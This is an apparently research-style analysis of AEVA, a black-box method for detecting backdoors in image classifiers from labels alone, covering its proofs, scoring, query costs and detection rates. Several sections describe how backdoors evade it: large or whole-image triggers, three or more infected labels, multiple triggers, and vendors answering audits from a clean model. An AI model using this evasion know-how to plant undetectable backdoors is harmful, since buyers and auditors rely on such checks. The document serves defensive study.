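The search must still find the trigger rather than one of the faint, spread-out perturbations that also change the label. A white 4×4 square on a mid-grey background changes 48 values by 0.5 each, so its L1 norm is 24 and its Euclidean length is 3.5. HopSkipJumpAttack's median Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.41, and a perturbation of that length has an L1 norm of at most 23. The full patch and the faint perturbation can therefore have about the same L1 norm, but the patch's Euclidean length is about eight times larger. A search that minimises Euclidean length would return the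 faint perturbation unless a small part of the trigger is enough to reach the boundary.

AEVA's L1 penalty should favor the patch. But in the label-only version, Guo and colleagues handle the L1 constraint by rescaling the gradient estimate, which doesn't change the estimate's direction. The shape of the perturbation therefore depends mostly on where the gradient is largest.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, compared the average change a trigger causes in a network's internal activations with the change caused by adversarial perturbations. Each perturbation could change an input value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. For BadNets patches, perturbations that led to the target label had effects very different from the trigger's until the last layers. The effects became similar much earlier for WaNet, which warps the whole picture slightly,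 and for BPP, which coarsens its colours. The limit rules out a bold patch but allows faint changes across the picture. AEVA has no such limit, so the result doesn't contradict it, but it shows that a backdoor need not shape every kind of adversarial perturbation.

### A linear model with two input values

Lemma 2 concerns a model whose output is a weighted sum θ·x of the input values, trained to minimise squared error. Guo and colleagues prove that as the number of poisoned examples N_b goes to infinity, the share of the perturbation outside the trigger goes to zero:

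‖(1 − m)·μ‖₁ / ‖μ‖₁ → 0

A picture with only two values is enough to follow the proof. The first value, x₁, is an ordinary feature. The second, x₂, is the trigger pixel, which is 0 in every clean picture. Half of the N_o clean pictures are (1, 0) with label +1, and the other half are (−1, 0) with label −1. The attacker adds N_b poisoned pictures, half of them (1, 1) and half (−1, 1), all with label +1. The total squared error is

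N_o·(θ₁ − 1)² + N_b·θ₁² + N_b·(θ₂ − 1)²

The training loss is smallest at θ₂ = 1 and θ₁ = N_o/(N_o + N_b). Training on the poisoned pictures makes the model predict +1 whenever x₂ = 1, regardless of x₁, and rely less on x₁.

The tester looks for a perturbation μ that moves the output to a target value y. The gradient of the squared error with respect to μ is 2(θ·(x + μ) − y)·θ, which is a number times θ. Every step of gradient descent therefore runs along θ, and the share of μ that falls outside the trigger is θ₁/(θ₁ + θ₂). If 10% of the training pictures are poisoned, roughly the proportion in the AEVA experiments, θ₁ is 0.9 and the share is 47%. The share falls to 1% only when 99% of the training pictures are poisoned. As the poisoned proportion approaches 100%, θ₁ approaches zero and the model loses its ability to tell clean pictures apart. This conflicts with the threat model, in which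 the attacker leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

The example becomes more favourable to AEVA with a realistic number of pixels. Suppose the ordinary evidence is spread evenly over 3,024 values and the trigger over 48, and that training also spreads the weights evenly. With 10% poisoning, each ordinary value has a weight of 0.9/3,024 and each trigger value a weight of 1/48, which is 70 times as large. The trigger still holds only 53% of the total weight, but its entries form a peak because there are so few of them. This doesn't require a huge number of poisoned pictures. If the patch covered half the picture, its entries would be only 1.1 times as large as the others. Lemma 2 would hold for that patch too, since it concerns only the total outside the mask, so it doesn't by itself predict a peak.

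It also does not separate infected labels from clean ones. The gradient is a multiple of θ whatever value the tester aims for, so a perturbation towards −1 has the same shape as one towards +1, with the signs reversed. In the example, only the range of pixel values would make the two differ, because a trigger pixel already at 0 cannot go any lower.

### Kernel regression

Lemma 3 covers a model that can learn curved boundaries. Kernel regression gives a new picture a weighted average of the training labels, in which similar pictures count more. Guo and colleagues use the weight exp(−γ‖x − x'‖²), where a large γ means that only very similar pictures count. Let S be the total weight of the clean training pictures, S_y the part that belongs to clean birds, and Ŝ the weight of the poisoned pictures. The probability of "bird" is then

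φ = (S_y + Ŝ) / (S + Ŝ)

A tester who follows the gradient of log φ moves the picture towards the poisoned examples. Those examples all have the same pixel values in the trigger region, so their contributions to the gradient add up there. Elsewhere they differ as much as ordinary pictures do, so their contributions mostly cancel. Guo and colleagues conclude that with infinitely many poisoned examples, the perturbation has an expected value of zero outside the trigger region. Inside that region, the perturbation replaces the picture's values with the trigger's.

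The proof has a gap. The gradient of log φ is

a·∇Ŝ + a·∇S_y − b·∇(S − S_y), with a = 1/(S_y + Ŝ) − 1/(S + Ŝ) and b = 1/(S + Ŝ)

The last term pushes the picture away from clean examples of other classes. Both it and the first term shrink in proportion to 1/N_b. In the first term, ∇Ŝ grows in proportion to N_b while a shrinks in proportion to 1/N_b². Adding poisoned examples therefore never makes the last term negligible compared with the first, although Guo and colleagues drop it because they take the first term to dominate when N_b is large.

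The conclusion may still be roughly right for a different reason. Outside the patch, the poisoned examples look much like clean examples of other classes. The pull towards the poisoned examples and the push away from those classes should therefore largely cancel there, whatever the poisoning rate. The remaining pull outside the patch is towards the features of real birds.

A perturbation can also be large even if its expected value is zero. In the proof, when γ is small, the perturbation moves every pixel outside the patch to the average value. A pixel at 0.2 rises by 0.3 and one at 0.8 falls by 0.3, so the changes average to zero. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average size of these changes is 0.25, which adds up to 756 over the 3,024 values outside a 4×4 patch. A white patch would contribute only about 24. Guo and colleagues consider a small γ unusual, because distant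 training pictures would then influence the output too much for an accurate classifier. When γ is large, the shift toward the average outside the patch vanishes at most points, and the perturbation does concentrate on the trigger.

Neither proof includes the L1 penalty, and neither model is a deep network. Theory connects very wide networks to kernel methods, but those methods use other kernels and a different formula from the weighted average in Lemma 3.

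### The singularity in real networks

Guo and colleagues then examined the backdoored CIFAR-10 ResNet-44 with the 4×4 trigger, using white-box access so that errors in the gradient estimate could not affect the result. A few pixels had far larger values than the rest in perturbations towards the infected label, but not in perturbations towards uninfected labels. They call this concentration the adversarial singularity phenomenon. It doesn't appear in every picture. For 47% of single pictures, the largest entry in the perturbation towards an infected label stayed below the threshold for calling the label infected, so a tester needs several pictures per label.

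Guo and colleagues also mapped perturbations computed from labels alone, using TinyImageNet models with each of the four attacks. The infected labels again had sharp peaks. But the maps are better as an illustration of the effect than as a test of it, because the models were chosen from those that AEVA had already classified correctly. To draw the maps, they also kept only the perturbation with the highest peak for each source class, then added the results across classes. Adding them reinforces peaks on a shared trigger and flattens peaks in scattered places, so the contrast is stronger than it would be for single images.

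The detection results are better evidence. AEVA correctly identified at least 86.7% of the infected models for every attack and dataset with about 10% of the training data poisoned, so it doesn't need the infinite poisoning that the lemmas assume. These tests used separate perturbations for each picture, so they support Algorithm 1 but don't show that Equation 6 leads to it.

Other work gives some reason to expect perturbations computed separately for each picture to resemble one shared across pictures. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed that both kinds exploit the same shortcut when the target label is infected. Their white-box detector computes both and measures their similarity, and it separated infected from clean models almost perfectly when Guo and colleagues ran it for comparison. *TOP* (2021) bases its detector on a related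 observation. It reports that a perturbation computed for one picture works on other pictures more often in poisoned models than in clean ones, for a variety of models and triggers.

In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) perturbed images to make backdoored models misclassify them, without aiming for any particular label. The models were highly likely to assign these images the backdoor's target label, and the images' internal features closely resembled those of images containing the trigger. This resemblance was absent when the perturbations were computed on clean models. One explanation, given in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022), is that the attack tends to activate the same neurons as the trigger.

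This pattern does not always hold. On CIFAR-100, Karayalçin and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on vision transformers took only about 5% of clean pictures to the target label of a BadNets backdoor, even at the higher poisoning rates. For blended triggers, the figure was 0.2%. Their results on CIFAR-10 were closer to those of Niu and colleagues, so the effect may depend on having few classes. AEVA is less affected because it pushes pictures towards each label in turn and doesn't rely on the target label being the easiest to reach.

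A perturbation that uses the backdoor may peak away from the pixels the attacker chose. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, computed adversarial examples for a smoothed version of a poisoned classifier. People then picked out colours or cropped pieces from the resulting images, and these worked as alternative triggers. Such a peak is still useful for testing whether a label is infected, but it is poor evidence of what the original trigger looked like.

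### Peaks without a backdoor

The lemmas don't establish whether clean labels also produce peaks. The experiments indicate that they usually don't in the models that Guo and colleagues trained, since AEVA flagged no label in 95.4% of the uninfected CIFAR-10 models and 99.2% of the uninfected TinyImageNet models. But a clean model can have a weakness that looks much like a backdoor.

Popovic and colleagues searched for small triggers in models from a public competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge. In three of its four datasets, the triggers that worked best on clean models tended to push inputs toward one class. For handwritten digits that class was 8, because a small patch can easily make other digits look like an 8. Whenever their method identified the wrong target label for a digit model with a patch backdoor, that label was 8.

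They used confidence scores and searched for shared patches, so their results don't give a false alarm rate for AEVA. But if changing a few pixels can make a classifier predict a class even without a backdoor, adversarial perturbations toward that class should also be concentrated. A tester who sees only labels would have trouble telling that concentration from one caused by a planted backdoor.

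## From perturbations to a verdict, and how many queries it takes

Clean labels can produce peaks too, so AEVA computes many perturbations for each label, reduces them to one score per label, and tests whether any label scores far above the rest.

### Scoring one label

Suppose the tester wants a score for "bird" in a CIFAR-10 model. The tester takes 40 pictures from each of the other nine classes, plus 40 birds to use in the boundary searches. Algorithm 1 in Guo and colleagues' paper then goes through these steps:

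1. For each of the 360 other pictures, compute a perturbation that moves it to the label "bird".
2. Take the absolute values of the perturbation and divide them by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The largest is the picture's adversarial peak.
3. For each source class, keep only the largest of the 40 peaks, which is the global adversarial peak (GAP) for that class.
4. Add up the nine GAPs.

As a formula, the score of label t is

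R(t) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ( ‖μᵢⱼ‖_∞ / ‖μᵢⱼ‖₁ )

where μᵢⱼ is the perturbation for picture j of class i, the sum runs over all classes except t, and ‖μ‖_∞ is the largest absolute value in μ. The tester repeats the procedure for every label.

Dividing by the sum removes the perturbation's overall size and leaves its shape. A perturbation spread evenly over all 3,072 values has a peak of 0.0003, and one spread evenly over the 48 values of a 4×4 patch has a peak of 0.021. Summed over nine source classes, these peaks would give scores of 0.003 and 0.19.

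Keeping the largest of the 40 peaks makes sense because many perturbations towards an infected label have no unusual peak, and an average would dilute the ones that do. Guo and colleagues don't explain why they then add up the GAPs across classes, but the sum limits how much one unusual picture can change the score. If a clean label has nine GAPs of 0.0075 and one of them jumps to 0.03, the score rises by a third, whereas a score based on the largest peak over all 360 pictures would quadruple.

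### Why six pictures are not enough

Guo and colleagues use the maximum peak because, in a sample of 1,000 perturbations for their ResNet-44, 47% of infected-label peaks fell within the clean range. If the pictures are independent, the chance that all k peaks fall within that range is 0.47ᵏ, or about 1% for six pictures. The paper's introduction puts the chance that an infected peak exceeds the clean range at around 60%, while the study implies 53%. At 60%, six pictures would miss the backdoor about 0.4% of the time.

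The independence assumption matters much more than this discrepancy. All the perturbations came from one model, so the study can't show how much the miss rate varies between models. Suppose that in nine models out of ten a single picture misses with probability 0.41, and that in the tenth no picture shows the peak. The average miss rate is still 0.47, but six pictures together miss about 10% of infected labels, and adding more pictures barely helps.

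The detection results suggest that something like this happens. With 360 pictures per label, the formula gives a miss probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁸, yet AEVA was wrong on 13.3% of the BadNets models on CIFAR-10. Some of those errors may be extra flags rather than misses, since Guo and colleagues count an infected model as correct only if AEVA flags the infected label and no other. On Tiny ImageNet, the best results took 32 pictures per class, which is 6,368 pictures per label.

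The formula also leaves out clean labels, whose largest peak grows as the tester adds pictures. If T is the highest of 1,000 clean peaks and the tester draws 360 new ones from the same distribution, the probability that at least one exceeds T is 360/1,360, or 26%. Guo and colleagues note that T could be set higher, since the infected peaks have a long tail, but the tester would then need more pictures. In their final method, they drop the fixed threshold on peaks and compare one model's labels with each other.

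### The test on ten real scores

The comparison uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The code repository for AEVA, *Detecting Backdoors in Black-box Neural Networks via Adversarial Extreme Value Analysis* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2022), gives the scores for a CIFAR-10 model with a 4×4 trigger and one infected label:

| Label | Score | Anomaly index |
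|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1453 | 8.37 |
| 1 | 0.0823 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.0611 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 0.0653 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.0620 | −0.55 |
| 5 | 0.0647 | −0.26 |
| 6 | 0.0533 | −1.49 |
| 7 | 0.0690 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.0928 | 2.74 |
| 9 | 0.0737 | 0.70 |

The median of the ten scores is 0.0671, the average of the fifth and sixth smallest, 0.0653 and 0.0690. The scores' distances from this median, in increasing order, are 0.0019, 0.0019, 0.0024, 0.0052, 0.0060, 0.0066, 0.0139, 0.0152, 0.0256 and 0.0782. The median of these distances is the MAD, 0.0063.

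The next step is to multiply the MAD by 1.4826. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, and 1.4826 is 1/0.6745, so the scaled MAD estimates the standard deviation. Here the scaled MAD is 0.00934. The anomaly index of label 0 is 0.0782/0.00934 = 8.37, and that of label 8, the next highest, is 0.0256/0.00934 = 2.74. AEVA flags every label with an index above 4, so it correctly flags only label 0.

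An ordinary standard deviation would not work here, because the outlier inflates it. Label 0 lies only 2.6 ordinary standard deviations above the mean. With ten values, none can lie more than 9/√10 (about 2.85) standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold of 4 would never flag anything.

A second example in the repository shows why the test compares labels within a model. The model is a ResNet-44 with scattered triggers instead of a solid square. Its infected label scores 0.364, with an index of 10.46, and the next highest label scores 0.207, with an index of 1.64. The lowest score of any clean label in this model is 0.163, higher than the infected label's 0.145 in the first model, so no fixed cut-off on the scores could have classified both models correctly.

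### How many labels, and how many infected

Guo and colleagues chose the threshold of 4 empirically, using a separate set of infected and clean models. A buyer usually has no such set, and Popovic and colleagues assume that the tester has only one model and cannot train others. The buyer can still use 4, which worked on three data sets and two families of networks, but one team trained all those models in much the same way. In the first example, a threshold of 2.5 would also have flagged label 8.

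If the scores of clean labels followed a normal distribution and the MAD were exact, a clean label would exceed 4 about three times in 100,000. Only about one clean CIFAR-10 model in 3,000 would then be falsely flagged, but 4.6% were in the experiments. One likely reason is that ten scores give a poor estimate of the spread. For normally distributed scores, the scaled MAD has a typical error of about 1.17/√n with n labels, which is 37% for 10 labels and 8% for 200. If the MAD is half its true value, a threshold of 4 acts as a threshold of 2, and the chance that at least one of ten clean labels exceeds it is roughly a fifth. Among clean Tiny ImageNet models, which have 200 labels, only 0.8% were falsely flagged.

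With two labels the test fails completely. The median lies halfway between the two scores, so the indices are always +0.67 and −0.67. AEVA could therefore never flag a classifier that only separates "tumour" from "no tumour", however extreme one of its scores was. Guo and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem. When they had clean pictures for only a few classes, the index stayed low, so AEVA never flagged an uninfected model.

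The test also works only if most of the labels are clean. If labels 1 and 2 in the first example were infected too, each scoring 0.1453, the median would rise slightly, to 0.0714, but the MAD would more than double, to 0.0138. All three infected labels would then have an index of 3.6, and the model would pass. With two infected labels the index would have stayed at 8.37, and with five it would be 0.67. Popovic and colleagues raise the same objection to outlier tests in general, because in some attacks every class has its own target label, so no label stands out.

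### Counting the queries

A full test pushes pictures from every class towards every other class. With n labels and 40 pictures per class, this requires 40·n·(n − 1) perturbations, which is 40 × 10 × 9 = 3,600 for CIFAR-10 and 40 × 200 × 199 = 1,592,000 for Tiny ImageNet. At 200 queries per gradient estimate, one round of estimates takes 720,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and about 318 million for Tiny ImageNet.

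The paper specifies 40 samples per class, but the repository's instructions give only a default of 40 samples. If the code used 40 samples in total for each suspected label, a round on CIFAR-10 would take 80,000 queries.

Neither Guo and colleagues' paper nor the repository's instructions give the number of rounds or the total number of queries. AEVA borrows from an attack by Chen and colleagues, who needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries for a targeted perturbation on CIFAR-10 about as small as a white-box attack finds, and who capped queries at 25,000. A version of that attack in a Python library for testing models, documented in the HEART library's *Source code for heart_library.attacks.evasion.hop_skip_jump*, runs 50 rounds by default and starts with 100 queries per estimate. If that number then grows with the square root of the round, as in Chen and colleagues' schedule, 50 rounds use about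 24,000 queries. With AEVA's fixed 200 queries per estimate, they would use 10,000, plus roughly 1,000 for the boundary searches.

A detector may be able to stop earlier than an attacker because it needs the perturbation to peak in the right place, not to be as short as possible. In the idealised case of a gradient spread evenly over a 4×4 patch, ten rounds were enough to raise most of the patch above the noise. The table shows the total queries for one round, for ten, and for the lower end of Chen and colleagues' range. The times in brackets assume Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 queries a minute.

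| Data set | Perturbations | 200 queries each | 2,000 queries each | 5,000 queries each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,600 | 720,000 (6.7 hours) | 7.2 million (2.8 days) | 18 million (6.9 days) |
| CIFAR-100 | 396,000 | 79 million (31 days) | 792 million (10 months) | 2.0 billion (2.1 years) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,592,000 | 318 million (4 months) | 3.2 billion (3.4 years) | 8.0 billion (8.4 years) |

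The last column is probably too low for the two larger data sets. After 5,000 queries on CIFAR-100, the targeted perturbations that Chen and colleagues found for a ResNet still had a median length of 0.92, compared with 0.41 on CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet images also have four times as many values as CIFAR images.

The number of queries rises steeply with the number of labels, because doubling the labels roughly quadruples the number of perturbations. A single round on a standard ImageNet classifier with 1,000 labels would need 40 million perturbations and 8 billion queries.

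A tester can save the most queries by using fewer source classes. Reducing the pictures per class from 40 to 32, which was enough on Tiny ImageNet, saves only a fifth of the queries. Guo and colleagues found that AEVA could still detect most BadNets backdoors on that dataset with clean pictures from only eight classes. If the tester pushed pictures from eight classes towards all 200 labels, a round would take about 12.7 million queries, or five days at the same rate, instead of 318 million. The tester would still need at least one picture of every class to start the boundary searches.

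### Local copies and online services

These numbers are manageable if the buyer has the model as a sealed program on a local machine. Popovic and colleagues' detector, which uses confidence scores, tries 10,000 candidate triggers per label on 32 pictures each. For a CIFAR-10 network this took 66 seconds on one V100, a graphics processor from 2017, or about 4,800 pictures a second. At that speed, the 18 million queries in the table would take about an hour. A single round on Tiny ImageNet would take at least 18 hours, and probably longer because the pictures are larger.

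A buyer using an online service has to pay for the queries as well as wait for them. At an assumed price of $1 per thousand queries, the CIFAR-10 test would cost between $720 and $18,000, and the Tiny ImageNet test between $318,000 and $8 million. A large customer might negotiate a lower price or a higher limit, and a service that accepts several pictures per request would shorten the wait. Even with a hundredfold discount, the Tiny ImageNet test could cost up to $80,000.

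File formats can cause another problem, because AEVA's experiments used models that took pixel values as decimals between 0 and 1, while a service that accepts ordinary image files works in steps of 1/255. If the random directions have length 1, as in HopSkipJumpAttack, a change of size 0.01 alters a typical CIFAR-10 value by 0.00018, about a twentieth of one step. Rounding would erase most of these changes. A tester could instead change every value by a full step, for a total length of about 0.22. But these changes are more than twenty times as large, so a curved boundary distorts the estimate more.

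### When the service watches for repeated pictures

AEVA's queries look like an attack because AEVA sends the same kind of queries an attacker would. For each estimate, it sends 200 almost identical copies of one picture, and a full test does this thousands or millions of times. A fraud filter could spot these queries by comparing each new picture with earlier ones from the same account.

If the service blocks the auditor outright, the auditor at least knows that the test has failed. It is more dangerous if the service keeps answering but gives random labels to any picture that closely resembles an earlier one. The gradient estimates for every label are then pure noise, so all labels get similar scores and usually no index exceeds 4. The auditor would conclude that the model is clean.

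The auditor can check for this kind of interference by estimating the gradient twice at the same boundary point, with different random directions. On CIFAR-10, each estimate should have a cosine of about 0.20 with the true gradient, so the two should have a cosine of about 0.04 with each other. If the answers are random, the cosine between the two estimates averages zero. Chance alone produces cosines of around 0.018, so one pair can't reliably distinguish the two cases, but an average over 100 pictures can. This takes 40,000 queries.

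This check would not expose a vendor who recognises the audit and answers it from a clean copy of the model. Guo and colleagues' threat model doesn't include such a vendor, since their attacker only poisons the training data. An auditor could make the audit harder to recognise by spreading the queries over several accounts and months. Asking the vendor to exempt the audit from rate limits and fraud filters would be faster, but it would tell the vendor which queries belong to the audit.

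## Which backdoors the method finds and which it misses

Most of the evidence on how often AEVA's verdict is right comes from Guo and colleagues, who published it at the ICLR conference in 2022 and trained all the models themselves. Other teams have since rerun AEVA, mainly against newer attacks.

### Results on 1,440 models

Guo and colleagues trained 240 clean models and 240 infected ones on each of three data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), with 60 infected models for each of the four attacks. They divided the models evenly among five networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-44, ResNet-56, DenseNet-33 and DenseNet-58). Every infected model had one target label, picked at random. About 10% of its training data was poisoned, and the trigger worked on at least 96% of pictures. The table gives the share of models that AEVA judged correctly.

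| Models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 86.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Watermark | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | 93.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Invisible | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| All infected | 91.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Clean | 95.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% |

AEVA passes on an infected model only if it flags the infected label and no other, which is stricter than a buyer needs. If only "bird" is infected and AEVA flags both "bird" and "truck", the buyer rightly rejects the model, but the table lists this as a failure. If extra flags are as common in infected models as false alarms are in clean ones, they account for about 11 of the 20 failures on CIFAR-10.

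The figure for each attack is based on only 60 models, so small differences between attacks could easily be chance. On CIFAR-10, for example, AEVA detected 52 of the 60 BadNets models and 56 of the 60 for each other attack, but the true rate for BadNets could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 93%. The difference between data sets is less likely to be chance. AEVA missed 20 infected models on CIFAR-10 but only 8 on each of the other two data sets, probably because the outlier test is unreliable with CIFAR-10's ten labels.

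Changing the threshold of 4 would not remove every error. Guo and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a random infected model scores higher than a random clean one. It ranged from 0.930 for BadNets on CIFAR-10, where no threshold would separate the two groups perfectly, to 0.999 for watermarks on Tiny ImageNet.

The chance that a flagged model is infected also depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in a hundred on the market had a backdoor, only about 17% of flagged models would be infected at the CIFAR-10 rates, because false alarms from clean models would outnumber the real finds. At the Tiny ImageNet rates, 54% would be infected. A flag is therefore a reason for a buyer to look further, for instance by asking the vendor for the weights.

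### Faint patches and large patches

AEVA found watermark triggers at least as often as solid ones, although watermarks change each pixel much less. This makes sense because AEVA uses gradients. If such small pixel changes alter a model's output, the model must be very sensitive to those pixels, so a faint trigger should make the peak sharper.

However, the watermarks in the table were 4×4 squares, and attackers who want a faint trigger may need a larger one. In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 models with blended triggers. A 4×4 trigger worked on only 26.9% of pictures, an 8×8 trigger on 97.4% and a 16×16 trigger on 99.4%.

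AEVA struggles with large triggers. Guo and colleagues trained 60 more Tiny ImageNet models for each combination of trigger size and attack (BadNets or watermark). AEVA judged at least 71.7% of these models correctly when the trigger was smaller than 14×14 pixels, or 4.8% of the image, but it could not identify the infected label at larger sizes.

Larger patches are harder to detect for two reasons. The signal in each pixel value becomes weaker relative to the noise in the gradient estimate, as the signal-to-noise formula predicts. The peak also flattens, which more queries cannot fix. For an evenly spread perturbation, the peak falls from 0.021 on a 4×4 colour patch to 0.0017 on a 14×14 one.

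Guo and colleagues tested trigger size only on Tiny ImageNet, but we can make a rough guess for CIFAR-10 from the scores on their code page. The median CIFAR-10 label scored 0.0671 over nine source classes, or about 0.0075 per class. A perturbation spread evenly over a 7×7 patch would peak at 0.0068, slightly below the per-class score of a typical clean label. AEVA might therefore start to fail on CIFAR-10 at around 7×7, which is also 4.8% of the picture. The limit would be higher for networks that rely on only part of a patch.

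Later papers repeat the claim that AEVA is weak on large triggers, but not all of them tested it. Huang and colleagues write that AEVA may perform poorly on them because it depends on peaks, and Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) say much the same in *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*, but neither team ran AEVA. Only AEVA's inventors have measured its limit for patches.

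### Several infected labels

An attacker can also plant several backdoors. Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on 60 CIFAR-10 models with varying numbers of infected labels, each with its own 2×2 trigger. AEVA was right at least 78.3% of the time when fewer than three of the ten labels were infected, and it did worse with three or more. A third infected label is enough to defeat the outlier test, as in the worked example with ten real scores, so performance could fall even if the perturbations kept their peaks.

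Guo and colleagues reply that infecting many labels lowers the model's accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, models with more than 14 infected labels scored at most 57.61% on clean images, roughly three percentage points below a normal model. But a buyer with no clean model for comparison may not notice such a small loss. Some of Guo and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 models with one backdoor had lost almost as much. The least accurate scored 90.04%, compared with 92.31% for the least accurate clean model.

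The reply is stronger for classifiers with many labels, though for a different reason. Fourteen infected labels out of 200 would barely shift the median or the spread, so AEVA should still flag them. The attacker would have to infect dozens of labels to hide as on CIFAR-10, and the classifier would probably lose much more accuracy. Three infected labels are enough on CIFAR-10, which has ten, and Guo and colleagues concede that the attack can succeed on such small data sets.

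### Several triggers for one label

It is easier for the attacker to give a single label several triggers. Guo and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet, again with 60 models, using 4×4 squares in different places as triggers. AEVA correctly classified 81.7% of the models with two triggers but only 48.3% of those with three. Four or more triggers lowered the model's accuracy by at least 3.7%, which they consider too much for a stealthy attack.

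The AEVA paper attributes the drop to several triggers weakening the singularity. If the perturbation is split evenly among three squares, each gets a third of the total and the peak is lower. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a single 8×8 patch covers more values (192) than three 4×4 squares do (144), and AEVA did better on single patches of that size. One possible reason is that a network can rely on a few pixels of a large patch, because the patch always appears whole. Three separate triggers must each work alone, so the network has to stay sensitive to all three places.

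Guo and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by scoring each perturbation on the sum of its five largest entries instead of the largest alone. AEVA then correctly classified 93.3% of the models with two triggers and 88.3% of those with three, and its accuracy on clean models did not change. They don't say why this works. A likely reason is that chance produces one high value more easily than five, so clean labels get more similar scores and an infected label stands out more.

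The tester doesn't know how many triggers there are, so computing both scores would be sensible, and it needs no further queries. Summing more entries might also help with large patches, but it would also add up the noise in the perturbations of clean labels. Guo and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Scattered and irregular triggers

The shape of a small trigger matters much less. AEVA uses only the largest entry of a perturbation, so the affected pixels don't have to be adjacent. Guo and colleagues generated three triggers made of scattered pixels and used them to attack one label in each of ten CIFAR-10 models, two of each network type. AEVA identified the infected label in all ten. With so few models, the true identification rate could be as low as about 75%.

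Tests on Tiny ImageNet also covered three triggers with irregular shapes, with 30 models trained for each. AEVA's detection accuracy was 93.3%, 93.3% and 90.0%, close to its accuracy for square triggers.

AEVA detected the backdoors in all ten models with scattered triggers but missed about half of those with three square triggers, where it scored 48.3%. In both tests, three triggers apparently led to the same label. The data sets and trigger patterns differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but it's unclear how far AEVA's weakness against multiple triggers extends.

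### Too few clean pictures

A shortage of clean pictures can also cause misses. On Tiny ImageNet, AEVA did best with 32 pictures per class, and eight source classes out of 200 were enough to find most BadNets backdoors. With few classes the anomaly index stays low, probably because each label's score adds up only a handful of peaks, so one odd picture can shift it a lot. This spreads out the clean labels' scores, so an infected label's score has to lie further from them to count as an outlier. For a buyer with few pictures, a flag is therefore stronger evidence than usual, but a clean verdict is weaker evidence.

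### The case against whole-image triggers

The largest gap in AEVA's coverage is triggers that change the whole image. Guo and colleagues argue that this gap hardly matters, because a large solid trigger would be too visible. They consider a large faint one impractical because the infected model would also react to random noise.

Their argument for faint triggers starts from a first-order approximation. A watermark with strength a changes the probability of the target label by about

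a·(Δ − x)·∇φ

where x is the picture, Δ the pattern and ∇φ the gradient of that probability. If a is small and the label still changes, the gradient must be large. Every ordinary picture then lies close to the decision boundary, and Guo and colleagues conclude that a little noise would push many of them across.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-44, using watermarks of strength 0.1 and averaging over ten target labels. They added uniform noise of magnitude 0.025 to ordinary pictures and counted how many the model then misclassified.

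| Watermark | Pictures misclassified after noise |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 67.8% |
| 16×16 | 6.42% |
| 4×4 | 1.41% |
| 2×2 | 0.24% |
| None (clean model) | 0.2% |

The measured effect is large, but the approximation doesn't explain it. If the watermark is a random pattern, it moves a CIFAR-10 picture by a Euclidean distance of about 2. Noise between −0.025 and 0.025 moves the picture by about 0.8, but nearly all of that movement is perpendicular to the watermark's direction. The part along the watermark's direction is typically 0.014, less than 1% of the distance the watermark moves the picture, so a picture can be close to the boundary in one direction and still keep its label under random noise.

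The models must therefore have reacted to something else in the noise. If the watermarks looked like noise, the models may have learned to treat any fine grain as the trigger. In that case, the result would not apply to smooth changes, such as a slight warp or a colour filter.

The noise test is still worth running because it needs only labels and few queries, at most 800 for the 400 clean CIFAR-10 pictures that AEVA's tester already has. At the rates in the table, about 271 of those pictures would change label for a whole-picture watermark and about 26 for a 16×16 one, compared with about one for a clean model. A tester without a clean model for comparison could check whether most of the changed pictures get the same label. A stronger watermark, say at α = 0.3, might escape both this test and AEVA, because the model would not need to be so sensitive.

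### Warps, filters and hidden patterns

WaNet, which warps the whole picture slightly, is a harder case for Guo and colleagues' argument. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *SATBA*, tested it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The trigger worked on 99.9% of pictures, and accuracy on clean pictures was 90.3%, compared with 91.1% for a clean model. Huang and colleagues used WaNet and several other attacks on the same type of network, and their infected models had clean accuracy above 92% and an attack success rate above 98%.

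A backdoor trigger can be an image filter instead of a patch and work just as well. *FreeEagle* (2023) reports that a filter trigger had a success rate of 98.78% on CIFAR-10. The infected models classified 85.08% of clean images correctly, about the same as models with a patch trigger.

These numbers show that whole-image attacks can be effective without harming ordinary accuracy. None of the accuracy figures comes from noisy pictures, so we can't tell from them whether the models withstand noise, and Guo and colleagues' specific objection remains untested for warps and filters.

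Their point about visibility is weaker. Zhou and colleagues measured how much each trigger changes a picture, using the mean squared difference in pixel values on a 0 to 255 scale. On CIFAR-10, the difference was 90.2 for WaNet and 89.1 for a BadNets patch, so WaNet's warp changes the picture about as much as the patch does but spreads the change out. The difference for their own attack, SATBA, was 22.9, which means a typical pixel value changes by less than 5 steps out of 255. Visibility also matters only if a person looks at the pictures, which may never happen when an attacker uploads files to an automatic service.

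Guo and colleagues exclude backdoors that use style transfer as the trigger from their threat model. They add that such triggers are hard to use against a surveillance camera, since the attacker would have to change the background too. This is a fair point about cameras, but it doesn't apply to uploaded files.

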